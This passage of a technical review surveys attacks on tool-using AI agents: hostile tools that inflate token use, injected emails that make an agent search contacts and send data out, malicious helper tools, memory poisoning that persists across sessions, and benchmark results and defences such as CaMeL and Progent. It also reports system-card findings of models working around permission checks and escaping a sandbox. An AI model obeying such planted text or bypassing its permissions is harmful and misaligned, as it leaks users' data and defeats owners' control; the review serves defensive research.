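The factor of 658 is for Mistral Large on one benchmark, where output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. This was the shortest output under attack in the experiment, and the factor is so large only because the normal output was so short. Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, but its factor was only 66 because it normally wrote 1,298.

Extra calls explain little of the increase in output. The researchers used queries that normally need one tool, and they gave a competing attack six calls to match their own attack's budget. Going from one call to six would multiply the output by six. The remaining factor of about 110 comes from longer calls, because the tool required the agent to put a lot of filler in each request. Mistral Large would have written about 9,500 tokens per call instead of 87. A monitor that counted steps would have recorded about six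 calls, one more than the invoice job normally takes.

The agents still completed 76% to 96% of the tasks, compared with 84% to 100% with the unaltered tools. Completion fell by less than ten percentage points in most cases, but by 19 for one model. The automated search mattered more for reliability than for length. Hand-written text alone produced 33,000 to 71,000 tokens but succeeded in only 50% to 88% of cases.

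The researchers ran the models on their own hardware, so they could also measure energy use, which rose by roughly 100 to 560 times. The attack also slowed other users' work, because long runs occupy memory that a server needs for other requests. An ordinary task on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed, and in the worst case its speed fell from 5,093 tokens per second to 1,738. A single hostile tool could therefore slow every agent at a company that runs its own model, though a company that rents a model by the token wouldn't notice the slowdown.

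The tools returned placeholder data, and each query needed only one tool, so the experiment tested the technique under favourable conditions. Zhang and colleagues did not use the technique as a baseline for their own attacks, because its code is not public and its measurements differ from theirs.

### Why later calls cost more

The simulation counted only the tokens that agents wrote, but agents usually read far more than they write. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (Ding, Zhu and Liu, 2025) measured both in agents that were not under attack. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet read an average of 164,597 tokens per task and wrote 1,635, a ratio of about 100 to 1. It read so many because the agent's program resends the whole context with every request.

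This makes each call more expensive than the one before. Let B be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the context, which contains the instructions, the tool definitions and the task. Let m be the number of tokens that each call and its result add. An agent that makes one call at a time reads B tokens before its first call, B + m before its second, and B + (n − 1)m before call number n. Over n calls, it reads a total of

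nB + m(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = nB + m·n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

The B term grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the m term grows roughly with the square of that number. The table shows the totals when each call adds 500 tokens, excluding the agent's final reply.

| Calls | Tokens read with a fixed context of 4,000 | Tokens read with a fixed context of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,000 | 255,000 |
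| 10 | 62,500 | 522,500 |
| 20 | 175,000 | 1,095,000 |
| 40 | 550,000 | 2,390,000 |

With the small fixed context, making 8 times as many calls uses 22 times as many input tokens. With the large one, it uses only 9.4 times as many, because the agent was already reading a lot at every step. But the extra calls add over 2.1 million tokens with the large context, compared with 525,000 with the small one. A high amplification factor can therefore simply mean that the agent used few tokens before the attack.

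The formula also shows why extra calls usually add more tokens than longer results do. In the five-call run with the small context, doubling m from 500 to 1,000 raises the total from 25,000 tokens to 30,000, while doubling the number of calls raises it to 62,500.

Zhang and colleagues observed this rereading directly. They gave an agent a three-page document search and added 400 tokens of padding to what the tool returned. When they padded only the first result, each of the next three model calls read about 400 extra tokens, although the later results were unpadded. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent found the right document in all eight sessions. The test was small, and they discarded the token counts from two sessions because of unexplained jumps.

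The paper also compared sessions of the same length to separate the effect of padding from that of extra calls. Over four turns, the simplest attack raised the cost by only 25% to 31%. Across a larger set of 243 runs on six model families, the sessions in which the agent read the most were generally the longest. On Llama 3.3 70B, an attack that sent heavy padding from the start always ended within two turns. An attack that began with small, ordinary-looking results and enlarged them later kept the agent going, and the agent read about 17 times as much relative to its first call.

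Zhang and colleagues report a maximum factor of 14,293, but this is not comparable with the other factors in this section because they divide all the input in a session by the input to the first call, rather than by the input in a normal run. By that measure, the unattacked five-call run in the table has a factor of 6.25. Their dollar figures are easier to interpret. The median attacked session cost $0.72 and the most expensive cost $3.40, while no normal session cost more than $0.025. The normal sessions had a different task, so this comparison is also imperfect.

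### The same scheme in a deployed agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the same scheme of progress, retry and release on a working agent, with real bills from the model providers. They put the scheme into a skill for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and asked for three different amounts of filler.

| Model | Input tokens, normal request | Input tokens with the hostile skill | Input factor | Output factor |
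|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.3 to 16.4 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.7 to 2.9 | 3.0 to 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.8 to 5.1 | 5.7 to 15.6 |

These factors are far below 658, partly because the agents' normal token counts differ. The simulated agent wrote as few as 87 tokens in a normal run, while OpenClaw reads between 13,000 and 61,000 tokens for an ordinary request. Gemini, the model with the smallest normal input, had the largest input factor, as the formula predicts.

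The OpenClaw agents also avoided writing most of the filler themselves. In the simulation, the models wrote it out in full, but OpenClaw can run code, so its agents wrote short scripts to generate it. DeepSeek did this early on, and a fortyfold increase in the filler raised its input by less than 4%. When Dong and colleagues changed part of the required filler at each stage, DeepSeek updated its script. Gemini wrote some of the filler itself before switching to a script, and its total output never exceeded 1,273 tokens. Its input still rose sharply because it had to reread its context in every round.

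The two attacks might add similar amounts to a bill, even though one factor is 40 times the other. Ding and colleagues note that providers typically charge four to eight times as much for an output token as for an input token, so the 57,000 extra output tokens in the simulation would cost the same as 230,000 to 460,000 input tokens. The hostile OpenClaw skill added about 205,000 input tokens to Gemini's longest run.

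Providers can cache the part of the context that hasn't changed since the last request, which makes rereading it cheaper. In the runs with the most filler, over 90% of each model's input came from the cache. DeepSeek's total input nearly tripled, but its uncached input rose only from 5,076 tokens to 7,719. Dong and colleagues calculated their costs without a caching discount, so their figures are upper limits. For Gemini, the cost of a request rose from about 2 cents to 29 cents.

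The factors in the table compare the attack with an ordinary request of a similar kind, not with the same request without the skill. For one Gemini run that did have a matched normal run, the factor was 8.9. The attacked run made nine more model calls and six more tool calls, and took 56 seconds longer. Someone watching a chat window might notice such a delay, but the owner of a nightly job would have to check the logs. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study, which reported a factor of 6 to 7.

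The final answer was not always right. With the most filler, Claude used over 310,000 input tokens and didn't return the expected result. This failure is worse for the user than a slow success, but easier to notice.

### Skills that add work to every task

A hostile skill can lengthen a run without withholding anything, by describing a longer procedure. Zheng and Chen (2026) tested this in *SKILLBLOAT* with 50 real skills for coding agents, each paired with one task. They had a language model rewrite each skill to include extra work, such as longer reports, repeated quality checks or more reference material. The model tried 15 kinds of extra work, then used records of the agent's actions to revise the most effective version five times.

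The best rewrite for each task multiplied total tokens by an average of 5.4 to 10.1, depending on the agent and model. The medians were 4.0 to 6.1, and the maximum was 75.9. Less capable models were more susceptible. In Codex, the average was 10.1 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 6.0 for GPT-5.5.

In one task, the user asked GPT-5.5 to sort the experiences in a meditation log under four principles. With the original skill, it ran three commands and returned a short table. With the hostile skill, it ran 28 commands and edited files ten times, writing two extra reports and repeatedly revising them in response to made-up error messages. The cost rose from $0.21 to $5.41. Token use grew faster than the number of commands (26-fold versus 9-fold), as one would expect when each step adds to what the agent must reread.

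The user still got the table. Across all tasks, completion rates changed only slightly, falling from 94% to 88% for GPT-5.5 and rising by two to six percentage points in the other three set-ups. A language model judged completion, so small differences may not mean much.

Zheng and Chen chose the best of about 20 attempts for each task, which tends to exaggerate an effect because some attempts will show a large one by chance. When they tested ten of the rewritten skills on new inputs, without further changes, the skills kept 92% of their amplification on average, so chance seems to explain little of the result. However, averaging the factors gives a lot of weight to cheap tasks. For GPT-5.5, the average factor for tokens was 6.0, but the total cost of all 50 tasks rose by a factor of 3.5, from $133 to $464.

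An attacker who can't tailor a skill to each task should expect a smaller effect. In *Convergent Detour Hijacking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) published one fixed skill for each of nine broad kinds of work and tested them in OpenClaw on 491 tasks. Each skill was presented as a coordinator, with instructions for the agent to use other, harmless skills for preparation and checking before returning to the task. This slightly increases the range of skills used in a run as well as its length. In tasks where the agent loaded the coordinator and finished successfully, it made 1.4 to 2.2 extra skill calls and used 37% to 107% more tokens. Completion rates with and without the coordinator differed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

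Some of that increase may not be due to the attack. In a control test, Liu and colleagues gave the coordinator a bland description, and the agent loaded it in only 3 of 89 tasks. Average token use across all tasks still rose by 29%, compared with 58% for the full attack. Those three tasks are unlikely to account for a 29% rise, so ordinary variation between runs probably contributed to both figures.

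How often agents loaded the coordinator also depended on the kind of request. They loaded it in 78% to 97% of single tasks from the main set, which a language model had written. When three experienced OpenClaw users wrote 30 requests of their own, the agent loaded it for only a third of them.

### Loops with no release

A tool that returns the answer after a fixed number of rounds can do only limited damage. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built 14 simple tools without that limit. The tools' text directs the agent to another stage or another tool and eventually back to the start. Some tools contain instructions to repeat steps, some to refine repeatedly, and others to do side tasks that have little to do with the question.

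They added these tools to Qwen-Code, a coding agent that already had 44 ordinary ones, and gave it seven programming problems that every model could normally solve. Under attack, average token use rose by a factor of 5.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 10.9 for Kimi K2 Thinking, 22.4 for Qwen3-Coder, 101.3 for GLM-4.6 and 142.4 for MiniMax-M2. MiniMax-M2's token use rose from 46,000 to 6.5 million, and its running time rose from 82 seconds to almost 38 minutes.

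Most of the growth here came from extra calls, unlike in the simulation with the 658-fold increase. Lee and colleagues tested this on a simpler agent, using a method that suppresses the words models tend to use when they start to reconsider. The method shortens each stretch of reasoning but doesn't prevent another tool call. Even with the method on, the hostile tools multiplied DeepSeek-V3.2's token use by 15 on a set of mathematics problems.

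When the tools were not guaranteed to eventually return an answer, the agents' final answers were often less accurate. Accuracy on difficult science questions barely changed for most models, even as their token use rose by up to 11 times. But on a standard set of programming exercises, three models fell to single-digit accuracy, and on the mathematics problems two models lost about 37 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest that programming and mathematics involve more intermediate checks, where the tools can divert the agent. The agent then either runs out of budget or spoils a correct solution while refining it. Some Qwen-Code runs never ended on their own and produced nothing.

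The set-up favoured the attack because nearly a quarter of the coding agent's tools were hostile and sessions could last 1,000 turns. A default limit of 10 turns, like that in OpenAI's kit, would have ended most of these loops early. But in most of the cases that Lee and colleagues compared, agents wasted at least as much with 100 ordinary tools alongside the hostile ones as with the hostile ones alone. They suggest that the ordinary calls make the repetition less obvious and add more text to reread.

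### Reviewing tools and limiting their cost

Reviewing a tool before installation can catch one that openly asks for more calls. Yu and colleagues used an automated reviewer to check the code and description of each tool in several attacks. It rejected every tool that told the agent to continue, but accepted their own truthful status tools, which never ask for another call. Five scanners, most of them commercial or open-source products, flagged none of 22 of these status tools, and the best of four research detectors flagged six.

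The obvious versions of this attack may also be becoming less effective. Yu and colleagues adapted another attack that steers agents through a tool's return messages, and tried it on the same two tasks and two models as LoopTrap. It multiplied the number of calls by at most 1.5, compared with 7 to 10 for their own attack. Their adaptation may have been weaker than the original, though.

Review at installation can't help if an attacker takes over the service later, so the program that runs the agent also needs some control over what tools return. It could delete old tool results to avoid paying for them repeatedly, but agents often need them. Zhang and colleagues tested deletion on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, using two providers, and the agents completed only two tasks with each provider. When the program instead replaced old results with short summaries of the facts, the agents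 completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other. On a separate set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21% to 30% more than keeping summaries. A summary removes padding but doesn't stop a tool from requesting another call, so it mainly reduces m in the formula and doesn't change n.

A spending limit restrains both, but it can also stop the agent before it finishes its useful work. Zheng and Chen reran their most effective skills with output capped at twice the normal amount for each task. Total token use rose by only 24% to 39%, but the agents completed only 48% to 68% of the tasks. For the invoice agent, a cap like this would save money on the night of an attack, but the owner might find only one or two of the three totals in the spreadsheet.

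## Injected text that brings in tools the task does not need

A spending cap limits how much work an agent does, but not what kind. Injected text that gets the agent to use tools the task does not need can do much more harm than raising the bill, because the agent may send private data outside the company.

A run can go beyond its intended steps in four ways. The usual precaution for an unsupervised agent is a list of approved tools, but this reliably stops only one of the four, the use of a new tool.

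| What widens | Example in the invoice job | Does a list of approved tools stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The set of tools | The agent searches the company's contacts | Yes, if the list leaves out the contacts tool |
| The arguments of an approved tool | The agent writes the totals to a spreadsheet named in an email | No |
| The data an approved tool reaches | The mail tool returns messages from every mailbox in the company | No |
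| The agent's own permissions | The agent edits the list, or starts a helper agent without one | Only if the agent can't change the list |

An agent often reaches more data by changing an argument in a tool call, but new arguments and wider data access need different remedies. A program can check an argument before it runs a call, but the data a tool can reach depends on the account it logs in with. If the mail tool's account can open every mailbox, the owner has already granted that access, whether or not the job needs it.

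Agents sometimes exceed their permissions with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started helper agents with the checks turned off. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, and they made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored internally. An external tester also caught the model using a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it.

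Developers can provoke this behaviour far more often in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that started agents at a barrier, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. To get an agent to bypass a restriction, an attacker may therefore only need to make the restriction look like an obstacle to the user's task. An agent can also save a planted instruction in its memory or schedule a job, so that later runs also go beyond their tasks.

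### From an invoice email to an outgoing message

Suppose the owner of the invoice agent connects a whole mail toolkit, as is common, instead of choosing three tools. Li, Cui and colleagues note in *Les Dissonances* that LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole toolkits so that the agent can pick the most suitable tool and keep working when one is unavailable. The invoice agent now also has tools for searching contacts and sending messages.

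One supplier's email contains the correct total and, below it, a paragraph presented as the supplier's billing procedure. According to the paragraph, the customer's accounts staff have to confirm the amount before anyone records it, and the confirmation has to list those staff and go to a certain address. The run could then continue like this:

1. **The agent reads the email.** The context contains the request to enter three totals, the tool descriptions, the subject lines and now a condition for entering one total correctly. The contacts tool is available, and looking up the accounts staff seems like preparation for the spreadsheet.
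2. **The agent searches the contacts.** The result adds names, job titles and addresses to the context. The record now shows a procedure that is half complete, and the agent's own search makes the procedure look like an accepted part of the job.
3. **The agent sends a message.** It takes the recipient from the email and the contents from the contacts search and the invoice. The program sends the message because the request is valid and the tool is available.
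4. **The agent writes the totals.** It enters three correct rows and reports that it has finished.

The run takes seven calls instead of five, and the outsider has a list of the company's accounts staff. Both extra calls use tools the task doesn't need. If the owner had approved the sending tool for a nightly summary, the message would differ from a legitimate one only in its recipient and contents.

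### Harmless tools in a harmful order

Neither the contacts search nor the sending tool is malicious. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, calls this pattern a parasitic toolchain. Each tool complies with security policy, but the attacker gets the agent to combine them into a harmful sequence, such as a database query followed by an email, or a file read followed by a web request. The agent can also encode, compress or split the data between the two steps, so that the outgoing text no longer resembles what it read.

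*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers. It found that 8.7% of the tools had capabilities that such a chain could exploit, and that 27.2% of the servers offered at least one of these tools. The share of servers is higher because each has nine tools on average. These figures measure how common exploitable tools are, not how often attacks occur. The researchers also showed that they could assemble complete chains from real servers, sometimes using the tools of just one. They say the chains are possible because MCP does not separate the content a model reads from the calls it makes, or restrict tools to the access they need.

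Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simpler test for the risk of data theft. Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three capabilities in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside

The invoice agent's original three tools already give it the first two, since it reads a company inbox that any stranger can write to. The mail toolkit adds the third. But removing the sending tool may not be enough, because an agent can also leak data through a web request, an image URL, or a link that a user clicks. The spreadsheet is also an outside channel if a supplier can open it.

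The test applies only to theft. An agent with no outside channel can still delete messages, enter a false total or work all night.

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on an agent connected to GitHub's official MCP server, which lets agents work with code repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, a planted one led it to read the user's private repositories and publish details from them in a pull request, a proposed change to the public code. Willison points out that this one server supplied all three parts of the trifecta. Reading repositories and opening pull requests are routine for a coding agent, but they caused harm here because the agent's login covered both public and private repositories.

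The following month, another company, Aim Labs, disclosed an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files. The attacker only had to send an email. When an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and put private data in the address of an image. The employee's browser then sent the data out when it tried to load the image. The employee didn't have to click anything, and Copilot didn't need a tool for sending messages.

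Willison lists 17 such cases between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outgoing channel rather than by getting the model to ignore planted text. This works when one company controls the whole product, but a user who combines MCP servers from several sources can open a new channel that no vendor knows about.

### A tool that gets itself called

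A hostile tool can also enter a run without giving the agent any order, by offering to help with a tool that the agent already intends to use. Li and colleagues, who presented their study at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, identified several openings for such a helper:

- **Missing knowledge.** A Yahoo Finance tool requires a company's stock ticker instead of its name, so the agent first calls a helper that offers to look up tickers. GPT-4o-mini did this even though it knew the tickers and could use the finance tool without help.
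- **Awkward formats.** A YouTube search tool expects its input as a list separated by commas. An agent will call a helper that offers to prepare the list, or one that offers to check data or web addresses for other tools.
- **Recurring situations.** A helper that offers to deal with errors can enter whenever another tool fails, a point at which agents often try a different tool anyway.

Once the agent calls the helper, the helper can collect data or corrupt it. It collects data by requiring arguments it does not need. For example, a tool that checks a location might require the user's current address, which the agent fills in from its context. The helper corrupts data by changing the real tool's input or output. In one test, a malicious helper replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's, so the finance tool looked up the wrong company. Another helper, presented as a tool for checking financial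 data, raised every stock price by 10%.

The helper can also do its advertised job, which makes it hard to catch. Some toolkits load their tools' descriptions from a server when the agent starts, so a reviewer who reads the installed code may never see the text the model receives.

Li and colleagues built a scanner to test real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, another library for building agents. Of 281 tools, they could run 66 without paid accounts or complicated setup. For each one, GPT-4o wrote one helper to run before the tool and one to run after it, and the researchers tried each helper on five tasks. If the agent called a helper in fewer than three of the five runs, the scanner revised the helper and tried again.

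| Effect of the helper | Real tools affected, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| The agent called the helper before or after the real tool | 50 |
| The helper collected data connected with the real tool | 48 |
| The helper corrupted the real tool's input or output | 45 |

A tool counted as affected if the attack worked in at least one of the five tasks, but for most of the 50 affected tools it worked in several. The agent typically called a helper in all five tasks when it was placed before the real tool, and in three or four when it was placed after. The researchers chose the 66 tools partly for convenience, so the share affected could be different among the other 215.

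The attack worked best on the most capable model. When the researchers reused the LangChain helpers on other models, those placed before the real tool succeeded in 75% of attempts with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-OSS-120B and 26% with Llama 4 Scout. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with stronger reasoning more readily recognises that one tool could prepare the input for another. Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially as the weakest often made invalid calls. The researchers had also developed the helpers with GPT-4o, which may have raised the success rate on that model.

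Two common defences against injection made little difference. One marks tool results as outside content, and the other uses a trained classifier to look for injected instructions. With helpers placed before the real tool, the attack succeeded 78% of the time with no defence, 60% with marking and 77% with the classifier. With helpers placed after it, the attack succeeded 73% of the time with no defence and slightly more often with either one. These rates come from only ten tools, so small differences mean little. The helper is presented as an offer that fits the task, so there is no out-of-place instruction to find.

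### How often current models obey

Two benchmarks from 2024, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, established the usual way to measure ordinary injection. Researchers give an agent a legitimate task, plant an instruction in something its tools return, and check whether the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The benchmarks' original attacks are now too old to show how current models perform.

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on a newer benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in which people attack agents. The benchmark contains about 1,800 attacks from those competitions, selected because they worked on several models. The attackers aim to steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money, so a successful attack nearly always makes the agent take an action the task doesn't need.

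| Model | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | not stated | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not stated | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not stated | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The two companies used slightly different attacks and different safeguards, so a gap of a point or two between their models is not meaningful. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison had rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

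Attacks succeeded less often in OpenAI's own test, where GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI generates those attacks with the same automated approach it uses to train the model to resist them, so Gray Swan's result is probably a better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

Even a low success rate matters when an attack is easy to repeat. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has a 0.1% chance of following the injected instructions, the attack will succeed once on average.

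A fixed set of attacks also understates what a determined attacker can do. For a harder test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 91% against Opus 5 and 19% against Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic considers this test highly favourable to the attacker, because a real attacker could not practise on the exact scenario. When Anthropic turned on its probes, which inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them, the rates fell to 13%, 18% and 16%.

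In that test, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 happened when a different model answered the request. When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead, and about 64% of the requests in this test went to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. The security of an unsupervised run can therefore depend on which model answers, even if the run's owner doesn't notice the switch.

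Results for web browsing were much better. Without safeguards, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts across 110 scenarios. None succeeded with auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that reviews the agent's actions. However, the attacks came from earlier testing against Claude Opus 4.7 and were not adapted to the newer model or the safeguards.

All these tests count an attack as successful only if it reaches a harmful goal. An agent that opens an irrelevant email and then stops would not be counted, even though it took a step the task did not need.

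### Why longer runs are more likely to widen

Each additional tool result from an untrusted source is another chance for planted text to succeed, so an attack that lengthens a run can also help to widen it. Suppose every such result contains an injection, and each has the same chance p of making the agent obey. The chance that the agent resists one is 1 − p. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it resists all k of them is (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

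1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, the four results in the invoice job that contain outsiders' text (the list of subject lines and the three emails) give a 3.9% chance. Forty such results give about 33%. To keep the chance over 40 results below 1%, p must be at most about 0.025%.

Not every result contains an injection, so an estimate based only on the number of steps is too high. If one in ten untrusted results is poisoned, the chance per result falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance over 40 results is about 4%.

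The independence assumption is also doubtful. Gray Swan's tests and earlier tests from Anthropic allow a rough check because both include success rates for one attempt and for many. In the Anthropic tests, reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards.

| Test | Success with 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured success |
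|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are all lower than predicted, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 2% of runs have a 50% chance of obeying each injection and the other 98% are immune. The average chance for one injection is still 1%, but after 40 injections only about 2% of runs have brought in tools the task does not need.

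These attempts were also separate attacks, whereas the outcomes of successive results in one run can influence one another. An agent that has followed part of a false procedure may be more willing to follow the rest, as in the invoice example, and one that has recognised an injection may be more suspicious of the next.

If we don't assume the results are independent, the chance of widening over 40 results at 1% each can be anywhere from 1% to 40%. It is 1% if all the failures occur in the same runs, and 40% if no run fails more than once. The 33% is near the top of that range. Lengthening a run never lowers its chance of widening, but how much the chance rises depends on how varied the attacks are and how much the agent's vulnerability varies between runs.

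### Permissions fixed for each task

Since no model resists every injection, another approach is to limit what the agent can do when it follows one. The developer or a program decides what the task requires before the agent reads any untrusted text, and code outside the model enforces that decision.

Progent, introduced in 2025, checks every tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments. For the invoice job, the rules could let the agent list one folder, open messages from three known suppliers and write to one spreadsheet. They would block the contacts search, the outgoing message and a write to any other file, however persuasive the email was. A language model can draft the rules from the user's request. This saves work, but a mistake in the draft can permit too much or too little.

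CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and academic researchers, also from 2025, goes further by separating planning from reading. One model receives the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program for the whole job. A second model reads the emails and extracts the totals, but it has no tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks it against security rules before each tool call. A poisoned email can still supply a false total, but it can't add a contacts search because the first model has already written the program when the second reads the email. This also limits lengthening, since planted text can't add steps to the program.

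This protection reduces the number of tasks the agent can complete. In the CaMeL paper's tests, the protected agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some of this loss is hard to avoid. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a supplier's email requests, nobody can write the full plan before the email is read.

Fixed permissions also depend on the installed tools being trustworthy. Li and colleagues tested their helper attack on ACE, a system that writes an abstract plan before it looks at the available tools, then matches a tool to each step. They added a hostile tool described as looking up taxi fares. Its description matched the plan's wording more closely than the genuine tool's did, so ACE always chose it. They also tested IsolateGPT, which keeps tools apart and asks the user before one tool receives another's data. Its planner placed a hostile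 tool directly after the genuine one in all ten trials. The only remaining protection was the user's approval, which an unattended run doesn't have.

Narrower restrictions had mixed results on the ten tools that Li and colleagues used to compare defences. A filter that removed tools irrelevant to the user's request lowered the rate of helper calls from 78% to 67% when the helper ran before the real tool, and from 73% to 57% when it ran after. The filter left many helpers in place because they looked relevant. Another defence, AirGap, is meant to remove unnecessary private data from each call's arguments. It had no clear effect on the rate of data collection, which went from 49% to 55% when the helper ran before the real tool and from 46% to 44% when it ran after.

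A simpler option is to tell the model its limits and trust it to respect them. OpenAI tested this in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, using a policy that tells the agent when to ask the user for approval. The policy reduced harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks, from 18.8% to 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. An unsupervised agent also has nobody to ask for approval, so it has to wait or leave the action undone.

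Strict rules suit the invoice job because its owner knows the suppliers, the folder and the spreadsheet in advance. But an agent told to "check our suppliers' invoices for anything unusual" might have good reason to look up a contact, open an old contract or write to a supplier. Forbidding those steps will make the agent miss some real problems, while allowing them again gives it private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages.

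## Planted instructions that outlast the task or reach other agents

A step cap ends a run but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The agent may have saved a note, scheduled a job or sent a message, and any of these can start more work under a new step count. According to *strands.types.agent*, a reference page for the Strands Agents development kit, caps on turns and tokens apply to a single invocation, and the counters restart when the program reuses the agent. The kit also checks its caps only at the start of a turn, so tools that the model requested in the previous turn still run. An agent can therefore schedule a job in the last turn its cap allows.

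| Route | What the agent writes | What reads or runs it later | Which count starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A note, often worded as a preference or rule | The same agent, in a later session | The new session's steps and tokens |
| Scheduling | A recurring job, a checklist or a script | A scheduler or the operating system | Each new run's steps (a script that calls no model has no step count) |
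| Delegation | A message, a subtask or a shared file | Another agent | The other agent's steps |

### Notes that later sessions trust

Many agents keep notes between sessions. At the start of each session, the program picks out notes that seem relevant and adds them to the context. Suppose an email tells the invoice agent that its owner wants every total checked on the supplier's website, and the agent saves this as the owner's preference. The next night the email may be gone, but the note appears beside the owner's request and looks like the owner's wish. If the note adds three calls a night, every run stays within a ten-turn cap, but the agent makes 90 extra calls in a month.

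*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) sets three conditions for an attack of this kind. The planted influence has to survive the session, enter the context of a later one, and change what the agent does there. The original wording doesn't have to survive, so searching the agent's memory for the email's text may find nothing.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured these stages on six models. They planted text in documents so that a false memory about the user would be saved, for example that the user wants exported files uploaded to an outside address. They tested the later stages separately, with the false memory already in storage. The table covers memories meant to change an agent's actions, and later tasks on a related subject. A separate memory manager decided what to save and retrieve.

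| Model | False memory saved | Retrieved for a related task | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |

The whole attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mostly at the first stage. Once a false memory was in its context, the model acted on that memory more often than not, so switching to a more resistant model may do little to protect against false notes that an earlier model saved.

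Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a defence for models that save their own memories, combining a warning in the system prompt with markers around outside text. It cut the share of false memories saved to 2.5% or less for four of the models, but GPT-5.4 still saved 15% and DeepSeek 28%.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked the effect of a single poisoned tool result over long series of ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Each task ran in a new session, so the planted text could act only through the agent's memory. The tests covered five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna running the agent. With hand-written text, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system, and at least once in 15–46% of the series. When an automated search adapted the text to each memory system, the ranges rose to 9–46%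 of tasks and 30–71% of series.

The session in which the planted text arrives can show no sign of an attack. With the memory system Mem0 and the adapted text, the agent obeyed immediately in only 10% of series, but in a later session in 40%. An agent that acted on a bad note also often recorded the action in new notes, which created more copies of the planted text. In 37% to 63% of the tasks where the adapted text resurfaced, at least part of it came from these copies, so deleting the original note would not have been enough.

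A full memory offers some protection. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before the attack, the share of later tasks affected fell to 5% or less. One system, Letta, had no affected tasks, but with another, Memora, the agent still pursued the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of the series.

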